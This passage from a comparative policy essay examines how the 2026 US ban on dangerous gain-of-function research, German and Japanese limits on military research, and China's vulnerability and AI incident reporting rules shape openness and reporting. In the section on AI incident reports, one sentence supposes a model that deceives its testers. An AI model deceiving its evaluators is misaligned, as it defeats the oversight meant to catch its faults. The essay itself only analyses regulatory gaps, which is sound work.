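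NIH paused 40 projects. According to a *Science* article that Huxiu published in Chinese as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies and did not use live pathogens.

The order's deadlines for a replacement policy passed without one, which disappointed people who wanted stricter rules. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, called the delay "very disappointing" (Reason, 2025). American laboratories therefore spent more than a year under a suspension meant to be temporary.

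### The policy of July 2026

On July 20, 2026, the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which it released eight days later. Earlier rules mostly called for extra review, but this policy bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The research must aim at one of seven outcomes or carry a substantial risk of producing one, and it must be capable of causing serious harm to society. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, helping it escape immunity or treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. NIH almost certainly could not fund Fouchier's 2011 project under this policy.

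The ban covers any biological agent, so it avoids a gap like the one Fouchier found in the European list, but it requires researchers to predict results. Work that *could* produce one of the outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research, and an agency may fund it only after a review confirms that the ban does not apply. The policy also bars federal money for life sciences work in countries of concern, and has the Director of National Intelligence help draw up the list of foreign entities that researchers must avoid.

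Scientists judge their own proposals first and attest to the result in writing. If a project might qualify, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps assess its risks and benefits. The project then goes to a single national review body, which should answer within 90 days. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said their work did not qualify.

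The review body is to include specialists in biosafety, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security, and intelligence and defense agencies must have a chance to share what they know. This brings in security knowledge before the money is spent, as the Dutch academy had recommended. The arrangement is also sounder than NIH's role in 2012. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has said that funders will no longer evaluate their own work.

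This body, which the policy calls "independent third-party", is independent of the scientists and largely of any one funder, but not of the government. The funding agencies set it up, officials can sit on it, and the funder does not have to follow its recommendations. The White House must also approve every agency's plan for carrying out the policy. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish their names and report each year on its recommendations, so outsiders will be able to see more than they could under the 2017 framework.

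Agency heads can request a 30-day review if a project responds to a declared emergency or is "critical to national security", and if its benefits exceed its risks. They must first consult the president's science and national security advisers. The policy doesn't explicitly exempt such projects from the ban. But its annual reports may omit information that could compromise national security, so the work closest to state security could receive the fastest review and the least public scrutiny. On paper, the policy also covers military laboratories, because it applies to agencies that conduct research as well as those that fund it.

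Privately funded research faces weaker rules. A university with federal life sciences funding must report risky projects that others pay for, but a company without such funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Banning private work would require a new law. The ban also excludes purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, although a White House group will monitor how AI is changing biology.

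### Publication and reporting

The policy does not require manuscripts to get government approval. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says the government does not intend to impede publishing. Journals may choose to give risky papers extra review.

Still, grant terms can limit information sharing, and universities must avoid releasing anything that compromises national security. The policy does not specify who decides what would compromise national security when the research is unclassified. The 1985 directive was meant to prevent this situation. Grant terms that restrict publication could also put a university's export exemption at risk.

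Scientists who get an unexpected result face stricter demands. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop work at once and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Failure "to recognize and report" such a result can cost both the scientist and the university their federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Such a deadline makes it harder for a laboratory to withhold bad news. But the policy does not promise, as American aviation does, to waive penalties for honest mistakes. A scientist can even lose federal funding for failing to notice a danger, and five years without it would end many academic careers. Someone who is unsure whether a result falls under the policy has a reason to report it, but also a reason not to look too closely.

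Ordinary accidents come under separate rules, which NIH is also rewriting. Its current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft that NIH (2026) released for comment in August would extend them to naturally occurring human pathogens and toxins. Institutions would have to report any incident at the two highest containment levels, including potential exposures, and any release that could put the public at risk. The draft would probably improve incident reporting more than the 24-hour rule, because it covers far more laboratories and concerns events that staff can recognize.

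### A possible route for whistleblowers

The July policy also makes it easier to use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The act applies to people who knowingly make a false statement to obtain federal money, if the statement is "material", meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. Recipients must now confirm in their grants and contracts that compliance with the policy is material.

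Private people can bring these cases on the government's behalf. Someone whose case succeeds usually receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, and the defendant can owe three times the loss plus penalties. The act also forbids employers to retaliate against employees who bring such cases. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a case alleging that it had used falsified laboratory data to win federal grants. Joseph Thomas, the former employee who had sued, received about $33.75 million.

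A technician who knows that a professor signed a false attestation can therefore go outside the university and sue, with legal protection and possibly a large reward. Such a suit is practical partly because the work is unclassified, so a lawyer can read the evidence without a security clearance.

Such a suit would be hard to win, however. A scientist who sincerely but wrongly judged an experiment harmless has not lied, and the policy's vague definitions make such mistakes easy. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labeling it material. The new clause will therefore help a plaintiff but will not prove materiality by itself.

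Private plaintiffs also cannot use the act against many laboratories. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot use it to sue a state, and courts often treat state universities, such as Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, as part of the state. They cannot sue a federal laboratory like Dugway under the act either. These suits also begin under seal and can stay secret for years, so they are a poor way to warn anyone about an immediate danger. The act does not help an employee who thinks an honestly described experiment is unsafe. The 2026 policy provides an institutional committee and a contact official for that employee, but it creates no protected channel of its own.

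### Reactions and the missing guidance

According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Bhattacharya defended the policy on the principle that some "categories of research" are "too risky to pursue". Few critics dispute this principle, and they mostly object that nobody can tell which experiments the categories include.

Lipsitch's doubts carry particular weight because he has wanted tighter controls for more than a decade. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he says the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks officials meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also argues that scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run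 it.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that a broad ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's Allen Segal said the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful work. Those investments would reduce accidents but would not address the security advisers' original worry about what others might do with the results.

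Much depends on guidance that the funding agencies still have to write. The review body was due in October 2026 and the first instructions to institutions in November. The policy gives agencies until January 2027 to finish guidance suited to their own missions, and universities until the same month to set up their committees. By early December no agency appeared to have issued its guidance, and there was no sign of who would sit on the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects that the agency suspended in 2025, including the tuberculosis studies, on hold until the guidance and the review body are in place.

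## Universities that refuse military research: Germany and Japan

The H5N1 experiments had no military sponsor, but security officials in two countries had a say in whether the results could be published. About 60 German universities have tried to keep their distance from the military by adopting civil clauses, which are promises to do only peaceful or civilian research. In Japan, the national academy urged scientists to refuse military research, and for decades most universities largely did. If separation from state security protects safety norms, the effect should be easiest to see in Germany and Japan.

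### Where the civil clauses came from

The powers that occupied Germany after the Second World War banned military research in Berlin. In May 1991, soon after reunification, the academic senate of the Technical University of Berlin voted to keep the ban, citing the university's part in arms research before and during the war. The University of Bremen had adopted its own civilian clause in 1986. According to the university's *Civilian Clause Confirmed*, topics that might serve arms research must be discussed, and the university may then reject them.

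Clauses stayed rare for another twenty years. Only about ten German universities had one in 2000, but nearly 50 more adopted one between 2011 and 2015, often after student campaigns. Klaus Boehnke, a social scientist in Bremen, gives that figure in Times Higher Education's *Cyber agency puts German universities’ pacifism dilemma in focus* and says the idea had spread from Japan.

Most German university clauses against military research also rule out defense money and cooperation with military bodies, and some extend to events and internships, according to *Zeitenwende?* (Rieck, 2024), a paper critical of them written for the conservative Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Five of the 16 states have at some time written a clause into their higher education laws, though Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia later removed theirs.

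### How a clause works in practice

*Zivilklausel und Freiheit von Forschung und Lehre* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2026), the Berlin government's written answer to a member of the city's parliament, describes how the Technical University enforces its civil clause. The clause directly binds the administration, which accepts no contracts or grants for arms research. Researchers applying for outside money must state whether the project is mainly civilian or military. If something suggests a military aim, staff investigate, and the university's president makes the final decision.

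This happens two or three times a year. In almost every case, the researchers cleared up the doubts or the sponsor agreed in the contract to a civilian aim. The university approved the large majority of cases. The clause has never led to a legal dispute. The university does not check research that departments pay for from their own budgets, or work that staff do as a side job.

The test is whether a project primarily serves military purposes, such as developing weapons. The university accepts that armed forces may later use the results of basic research. A clause like this would not have covered Fouchier's bird flu project, which a health agency funded for medical reasons. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) notes that civil clauses generally leave out misuse by criminals and terrorists.

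Civil clauses have not always kept military money out of universities. According to Humanistische Union, a German civil rights group, Pentagon funding at several German universities became public in 2013, and some of those universities had civil clauses.

### The ethics committees

Germany's research organizations dealt with misuse separately. The argument over H5N1 led the German Research Foundation (DFG), the main public funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, to issue recommendations in 2014 and set up a joint committee. Universities then founded local committees to advise on "security-relevant" research, meaning work that someone could misuse to harm people, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. By the end of 2025, more than 120 of these committees served over 300 institutions, according to the DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für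 die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*.

The guide includes a model statute that universities can adapt. A committee has at least five members from different disciplines, preferably including a lawyer and an ethicist. The university's senate or a similar body appoints them, but nobody may give them instructions. Researchers should apply to the committee before they start a risky project, or as soon as a risk appears. The committee can also open a case on a tip, and the university's members must then answer truthfully and hand over relevant documents.

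Under the model statute, the committee should reveal informants' names only if it has to test their credibility. The committee need not follow up anonymous tips, and the statute has no rule against retaliation. Germany's 2023 whistleblower law protects people who report certain breaches of the law, so it may not protect someone who reports a dangerous but legal experiment.

A committee can approve a project, attach conditions or advise against it, but researchers do not have to follow its decision. The university's leadership receives a copy. If a university's own rules require a committee's opinion, the DFG asks for it with the grant application, and the federal research ministry has required applicants in some programs to consult their committee. A project could therefore lose its funding because of a negative opinion.

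Committees rarely issue negative opinions. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert counted at least 124 cases, nine of which ended in an outright negative opinion. The reported cases average about one per committee over the eight years. The true number is higher, because only about half of the universities' contact persons answered the latest survey, but a typical committee still gets little practice.

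In 2022 and 2023, the committees advised on at least 30 projects. They approved seven without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against two. One was an energy project that the committee considered an arms collaboration, and the other had Chinese partners known to work with the Chinese military. For work on dangerous pathogens, committees asked researchers to return to them with any risky results before publishing, or recommended stricter containment than the state authority required.

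Many researchers do not know they can get this advice. The contact persons estimated their committees' visibility at less than 50 percent on average. Outsiders also learn little, since the contact persons would not even name the field for half of the 30 projects.

### Bavaria's law and the federal debate

Pressure on the civil clauses grew after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Germany's academy of engineering called for abolishing them that year, and the federal government's expert commission on research later urged rethinking the strict division between civilian and military work. Klaus Kappen, technology chief of the arms maker Rheinmetall, called the civil clause "a relic of the past" in The Japan Times (2025). Dorothee Bär, federal research minister, told Rinke of Reuters that she favored reconsidering the clauses.

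Bavaria went furthest, with a state law of July 2024 that banned civil clauses and directed universities to cooperate with the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Cooperation became mandatory if the Bundeswehr requested it and the state's science ministry found it necessary for national security. A union and many other plaintiffs challenged the law.

On March 3, 2026, Bavaria's constitutional court struck down the compulsory part, because only the federal parliament may legislate on defense. It left the ban on civil clauses in place. According to the court's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the plaintiffs had not shown that the ban violated a basic right. Only a university or faculty could have argued that it violated academic self-government, and none had joined the case. Bavaria's universities had little interest in challenging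 the law. Their association, Universität Bayern, had broadly accepted the need for a cooperative attitude toward the Bundeswehr in a joint comment on the draft.

The court also said that the ban favors the freedom of individual scientists, since a clause can stop them from using their own results for military purposes. This is a fair point about a researcher who wants a defense contract, but the ban does less to protect the freedom of a doctoral student whose professor accepts one.

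Elsewhere, universities still decide whether to have a clause. HRK's *On security-related research and development at universities* (2026), a resolution by the association of German university heads, leaves that choice to them and recommends an open debate where a clause hinders such research. Kassel held such a debate in 2026. In a student ballot, 82 percent voted to keep the clause, and hundreds of staff signed a petition for it, according to Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release by staff campaigners. On November 4, the university's senate voted to change the clause anyway, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026). The draft amendment had removed the explicit commitment to civilian purposes.

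Supporters of the change argued that nobody can separate civilian from military research any more. Stefan Stache, a union representative in the senate, replied that civilian goods have always had military uses and that what matters is the purpose of the work. Stache seems right about most sponsors, since the university in Berlin has usually been able to settle doubtful cases, but the purpose is much harder to establish when a partner hides it.

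Two opposition parties in Bremen want to abolish the clause in state law, as does the Green politician who first proposed putting it there (Böhm, 2026, *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*).

### Japan's Science Council and the defense fund

The Science Council of Japan represents the country's scientists and advises the government. In 1950 it declared that scientists would never do research for war. It repeated the pledge in 1967, after news that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. Neither statement had legal force, but both shaped what universities considered acceptable.

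In 2015 the defense ministry started a fund for basic research with possible defense uses. By 2017 its budget had grown from 300 million yen to 11 billion. In March of that year the Council issued a third statement, upholding the earlier two and objecting that ministry officials would supervise the projects too closely. The Council asked universities to review the ethics and technical merits of any project that might count as military research, but did not tell them to refuse all money from the fund.

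Universities sent the fund 58 applications in 2015 and only 12 in 2018. The Council's statement cannot explain most of this drop, because applications had already fallen to 23 in 2016. The ministry had funded only four of the first 58, so the low chance of success may have deterred researchers as much as principled objections did.

Applications later recovered, then rose from 123 in 2025 to a record 291 in 2026. These figures come from a South China Morning Post article summarized by Vesti (2026), a Russian state news site. In the same article, Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University says that the Council has taken a more balanced view of dual-use technology since 2022. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes universities' shift toward defence research partly to their financial problems.

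The government has also changed the Council itself. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six scholars whom the Council had nominated, without explaining why. Under a law passed in June 2025, the Council changes from a government body to a separate corporation in October 2026. The new body chooses its own members, but the prime minister appoints its auditors and a committee that evaluates its work. Critics fear that the government will use these appointments to pressure the Council, though it is too early to tell whether it will. The law did not cause the surge in applications, which came before the law took effect.

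In July 2026 Japan's cabinet adopted a policy of building up defense research at universities and national institutes. Akahata (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, called it an outrage that would destroy the foundations of scholarship.

### Safety habits, or just less military money

The ethics committees that review dangerous research at German universities mostly did not grow out of civil clauses, under which some universities refuse military work. The committees began with an argument about a virus, and they serve about five times as many institutions as have civil clauses. In Bavaria, which bans civil clauses, 15 universities share an ethics committee that reviews security-relevant projects.

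A few places have tried to turn the refusal of military research into a working procedure. Committees in Darmstadt and Göttingen check projects against their university's civil clause. Thuringia's law requires universities to adopt such a clause, consider how people could misuse their results, and publish their conclusions. In 2017 the Science Council of Japan asked universities to review research that might be used for military purposes.

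The clauses and committees did little to improve incident reporting. Under the German model statute, researchers must tell the committee at once about a serious or unexpected risk, and the committee can withdraw its approval. But the committee meets in private, its members must keep what they hear confidential, and its annual report may be anonymous, so another laboratory with the same problem would probably never find out.

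Separation has done more to keep publication open. HRK expects security-related research to change how universities publish, and it worries about young scientists who need publications to get a job. It also proposes shared sites where researchers can work under tighter security. A university that refuses security-related research avoids these problems. The best model may be CERN, the European physics laboratory, which *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) cites in defense of civil clauses. The same article of CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

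Defense money does not always bring secrecy, however. In the Japanese fund's terms, the ministry promises not to restrict publication or classify the results. Universities willing to go without the money were in a good position to get such terms.

Critics say that refusing military work leaves researchers ignorant of threats. In 2022 journalists reported that visiting Chinese scientists might have passed militarily useful knowledge from German laboratories to institutions linked to China's armed forces without their hosts suspecting it. The DFG and Leopoldina concede in their guide that many ethics committees know too little about security policy and foreign countries to judge such cases. The Wissenschaftsrat, which advises the federal and state governments on science, has proposed a national platform to help. Germany's foreign intelligence service contributed to the council's position paper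 on science and security (Wissenschaftsrat, 2025).

The criticism is partly right. A civil clause based on the sponsor's purpose can miss a guest researcher who has a civilian scholarship and a military employer. But civil clauses do not stop anyone from listening to a warning, and there is no evidence that universities without them noticed more of these cases.

Critics also say that refusal pushes military research into less open places. Much of Germany's applied military research takes place outside universities, especially in the institutes of the Fraunhofer Society. But Rieck, who opposes the clauses, describes how aerospace research began moving from universities to separate national institutes in 1955, decades before most clauses existed. The clauses did not cause that move, though they may have helped to keep the work there. Such work can be hard to see from outside. The Berlin government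 told the state parliament that it had no information when asked about confidential research projects in the city.

### A microscope in Norway

Even a university that accepts no military money has to obey export controls. In December 2019 Norwegian police arrested a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology who had hosted four civilian doctoral researchers from Iran. The visitors had access to a scanning electron microscope, a common laboratory instrument sold since the 1960s. Researchers can also use it to study alloys for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so sharing knowledge of how to use it may require a license, which the professor did not have.

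A district court sentenced the professor to eight months in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction because the work was basic research and the knowledge was already public, a more generous reading than the Dutch court's in the bird flu case. A civil clause would not have helped, because the case was about the instrument and the visitors' access to it, and nobody had to show that the research served a military purpose. Germany's export rules also cover technical help to visiting academics, and 16 German ethics committees discussed export controls in 2022 and 2023.

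By the time of the acquittal, after four years of proceedings, the professor's academic career was over. Håvard Rustad Markussen describes the wider effects in *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The university began careful background checks on new staff and guests, and a former colleague testified that everything now went through its head of security. Nils Halberg, a biomedical scientist in Bergen, waited so long for a license to hire a Chinese researcher that the delay put the project's funding at risk. Halberg said such delays tempt laboratories to hire a less skilled candidate who can start sooner. NORCE, a Norwegian research institute, stopped hiring from Iran, China and Russia, which goes well beyond what the law requires under the appeals court's reading.

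## China: software flaws and AI research under close state direction

Chinese organizations have much less freedom to refuse the state than German universities, which can turn down military contracts. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Since September 2021, companies have had to tell the government about security flaws in their products within two days of discovering them.

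### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of sharing technology, people, money and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 became head of a new commission to direct it. Under the policy, private companies are meant to supply the military, and defense firms are meant to find civilian uses for their inventions.

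Foreign observers disagree about how far the policy reaches. In 2020 the US State Department presented it as a system for moving almost any useful civilian technology into the military. That year the United States began refusing visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the policy. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai replied in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials were treating an ambition as if it had already been achieved. State-owned defense firms protected their contracts, and private companies struggled to get the permits they needed to compete.

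Those barriers seem to have fallen since. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University studied Chinese military contracts related to AI from 2023 and 2024. They identified 338 organizations that had won at least two, most of which reported no state ownership. But companies choose to bid for military contracts, so the contracts are not evidence that the military can take whatever it wants from companies that do not bid. The rules on software flaws are better evidence of compulsion, because they are public and name the government bodies that receive the reports.

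### The 2021 rules

Some software flaws, called vulnerabilities, let attackers break into a computer. The most valuable are "zero-days", which the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. A researcher who finds one usually tells the maker privately and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing. The wait gives the maker time to write a fix, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the report.

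China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued the new rules in July 2021. A company that provides software or hardware in China must send the industry ministry a technical description of any flaw it learns of in its products, including the versions affected and the likely harm. It must also fix the flaw promptly and warn affected users. A company that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,700 to $77,000 at the time), according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021).

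Some summaries exaggerate the duty to report. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the security company Recorded Future, describes it as covering every flaw that anyone discovers. The text translated in *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) only encourages people who find flaws in other companies' products to tell the maker and the government. The difference matters little if the maker does business in China, because it must then pass the report to the government within two days.

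The rules also limit what researchers can publish:

- They may not publish a flaw before the maker offers a fix, unless the industry and police ministries assess the case and publish it themselves.
- They may not exaggerate the danger or release tools designed for attacks.
- During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish any flaw.
- They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker.

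Waiting for a fix is ordinary good practice. The ban on telling foreigners does more damage, because the same flaw often affects many companies' products. A Chinese researcher who wants to warn a foreign security firm or emergency response team must wait until the flaw is public.

### From the industry ministry to the intelligence service

The industry ministry has to share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces where the reports can go next. CNCERT/CC runs a database of flaws and shares it with organizations that are supposed to use the data in security products. One of them is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another is Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hacking of the American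 insurer Anthem.

The Ministry of State Security also gets software flaws directly from companies. Recorded Future reported in 2017 that one of the ministry's offices ran a second national database of flaws, and found signs that the office had delayed publishing serious ones so that Chinese hackers could use them. By 2023, 151 companies supported this database, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and supply at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso used the minimum for each tier to calculate that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year. Companies join voluntarily and can get preferential access to government contracts in return.

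Military-civil fusion plays a small part in this system. The China Software Testing Center, which helps oversee the industry ministry's platform, works to advance that policy and lists the Ministry of State Security as a customer. But the reports can reach the intelligence service through routine sharing between databases, which requires no military program.

Cary and Del Rosso documented who can see the reports but did not show that hackers have used them. No one has publicly traced a report from the industry ministry's platform to an attack. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rules had probably caused a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days, but it had less than a year of data. Recorded Future later counted a fall from twelve zero-days in 2023 to five in 2024, and suggested that China might be saving them for a crisis. Neither the rise nor the fall is strong evidence of stockpiling if both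 can be read as signs of it.

The system could also help protect Chinese users. If security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that companies have this access.

### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

Log4j is a free program that records what other software does. In 2021 it was running on a huge number of devices, from televisions to the servers of Amazon and Google. On November 24 that year, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Log4j, about a flaw that could let attackers take control of a machine remotely. Chen later warned Apache that people had begun discussing the flaw online. The flaw became public on December 9.

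The industry ministry heard about the flaw that day from another organization, 15 days after Alibaba had found it, according to *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* in the state-run Global Times. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about threats. It published no statement, and the news came out through the Chinese press. *Apache Log4j bug*, in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, noted that telling the software's maker first is normal in the industry, and that losing the ministry's support could hurt Alibaba's cloud business.

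Scott and colleagues could not establish whether the ministry had relied on the new rules or on its contract with Alibaba. The rules require a company that finds a flaw in a component of its own product to notify the component's maker immediately, which Chen had done by emailing Apache. If the ministry relied on the rules, Alibaba's lapse was failing to notify the ministry as well.

The ministry had some reason to complain, since Chinese companies and agencies also used Log4j and had lost two weeks to prepare. But they could have done little without a fix, and wider knowledge of the flaw would have made a leak more likely. Other Chinese companies also learned from the suspension that they could do everything a foreign software maker would want and still get into trouble at home.

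### Did Chinese researchers stop reporting?

If the rules frightened researchers, foreign companies should have received fewer reports from China. Scott and colleagues looked for a drop in the public credits that five software companies gave for reporting flaws. They found no effect of the rules at Apple or VMware. At Microsoft, credits to Chinese organizations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, but this was a year before the government published the rules.

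An American decision is a likelier cause of the drop in Chinese credits than the draft law, which was already circulating by then. On June 5, 2020, the Commerce Department put the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 on a list of firms subject to trade restrictions. Qihoo had earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020, but it earned only 11 afterward. Credits that named no organization rose at the same time, so Microsoft may have kept publishing some of Qihoo's findings without naming the company.

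That study ended within a year of the rules taking effect, too early to detect a slow decline. Cary and Del Rosso found a sharper change inside China. From 2018 to 2020, CNCERT/CC's database listed a few hundred new flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. In 2022 it listed ten. One foreign company told them that it reported flaws in its own products to the industry ministry, but the ministry did not tell it about flaws that others had found in them. Over the same period, the company received far fewer reports from China.

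Later figures do not settle the question. An analysis in War on the Rocks credits Chinese researchers with 27 percent of the flaws reported to Apple, Android and Microsoft from 2017 to 2023, but this average combines years before and after the rules. Recorded Future says disclosures have continued to decline but gives no count.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products published in the year to September 2026. Nearly all appeared in the international system that Western companies use. The rules have therefore not stopped publication, although Chinese firms still disclose fewer flaws than American ones. The figure covers only Chinese products, so it does not show whether Chinese researchers still report flaws in foreign software.

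The best evidence that China diverted reports of flaws from foreign software makers to the state predates the rules. In 2017 the police ministry barred Chinese experts from traveling to foreign hacking contests, where they had won large prizes for demonstrating flaws that makers could then fix. The head of Qihoo said that year that such flaws "should stay in China". Another company, Beijing Chaitin, said it would prioritize submitting flaws to the Ministry of State Security's database over entering foreign contests.

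### How American agencies decide what to disclose

American intelligence agencies also use zero-days, but no general law requires companies to report new flaws to them. The agencies find flaws themselves or buy them. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in 2017, officials decide whether to tell the product's maker. The review board includes intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury, and the NSA provides its secretariat. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for spying. The charter favors disclosure but allows the board to keep a flaw secret and review the decision later.

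The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, states that the US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Ten of these were cases from earlier years that officials had reconsidered. The office did not know how many of the 39 the products' makers had fixed. It also did not publish the number of flaws the government had kept, so outsiders cannot tell what share it disclosed.

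Congress's intelligence committees receive more detail in secret. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, agencies can keep some flaws out of the process, and the public reports due for earlier years had not appeared.

Keeping flaws secret can do serious harm. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool it used. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable unpatched computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

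The American process is therefore not very open. Its main advantage is that civilian departments help decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, while China has published no comparable procedure for making that choice. American researchers can also generally warn colleagues abroad without asking the government.

Collecting unfixed flaws in one place is risky even if a government intends only to help fix them. Katie Moussouris, who helped establish programs that pay researchers for reporting flaws, warned in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that countries copying China would create a trove for their enemies to steal. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act limits this danger by requiring makers to report a flaw within 24 hours only if attackers are already using it. Its reporting duties were set to begin in September 2026.

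### Incident reports and safety promises at AI companies

China has applied the same approach to accidents. National measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025, and they cover AI companies because these companies run networks. A company must report a serious incident to its provincial internet regulator within four hours, or within one hour if it runs critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include a leak of a million people's personal data or a direct loss of 5 million yuan. The company must also send an analysis of the cause within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

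The measures increase the punishment for hiding an incident. They also let regulators reduce or waive penalties for companies that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. This resembles the principle behind American aviation reporting, and it is a better incentive than the 2026 American biology policy's threat to cut off a scientist's funding.

However, the measures were written for damage to networks and data, so a model that deceived its testers would not clearly count. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover illegal content. A provider that discovers such content must remove it, correct the model and tell the regulator. Illegal content in China includes much political speech, so the same reporting channel serves both safety and censorship.

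American AI companies have few reporting deadlines as short as these. But when a Chinese company reports a fault, a competitor with the same fault may never hear about it. At Sverdlovsk, too, the base commander's report reached Moscow quickly but never reached the hospitals. The Chinese rules are less secretive, because makers must warn users who need to install a fix. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025, also has a chapter on early warning and emergency response (translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University). Still, officials hear first and largely decide what other companies learn from an accident.

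New legislation could change this. China's economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026, that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. A law could, for example, require regulators to publish anonymized lessons from incident reports, as NASA does with reports from pilots.

For now, much of what Chinese companies do about AI safety is voluntary. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behavior and be more open about how they manage risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute with a leading role in the alliance, also helps oversee the industry ministry's platform for software flaws. The commitments do not give safety teams the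 power to stop a release, so a team's independence depends on its employer.

### Raising an alarm from inside

An employee of a Chinese AI laboratory who reports a danger to the government has some protection. Under the Cybersecurity Law, anyone can tell the authorities about conduct that endangers network security, and the authorities must keep that person's identity confidential. In 2019 China's cabinet also told regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations or major risks.

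No Chinese law appears to protect AI whistleblowers specifically, or anyone who takes a concern to a journalist or a foreign researcher. The state secrets law covers science and technology, and an employee may not know in advance what officials will consider secret. Employees are therefore safest when they report a problem the government wants to hear about, and they have no safe way to report one that the government is partly responsible for.

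People can also be punished for warning colleagues. On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told other doctors in a private chat group about patients with an illness that looked like SARS. The city's health authorities already knew of the cases and had alerted hospitals internally. Police accused Li of spreading false information and reprimanded him. He died of Covid in February 2020, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March, after public anger and an official investigation.

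### Why the models are open

Chinese AI companies release more of their models than American companies do, so close state direction does not make all Chinese research secretive. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, and Anthropic at first gave only selected organizations any access to Claude Mythos Preview.

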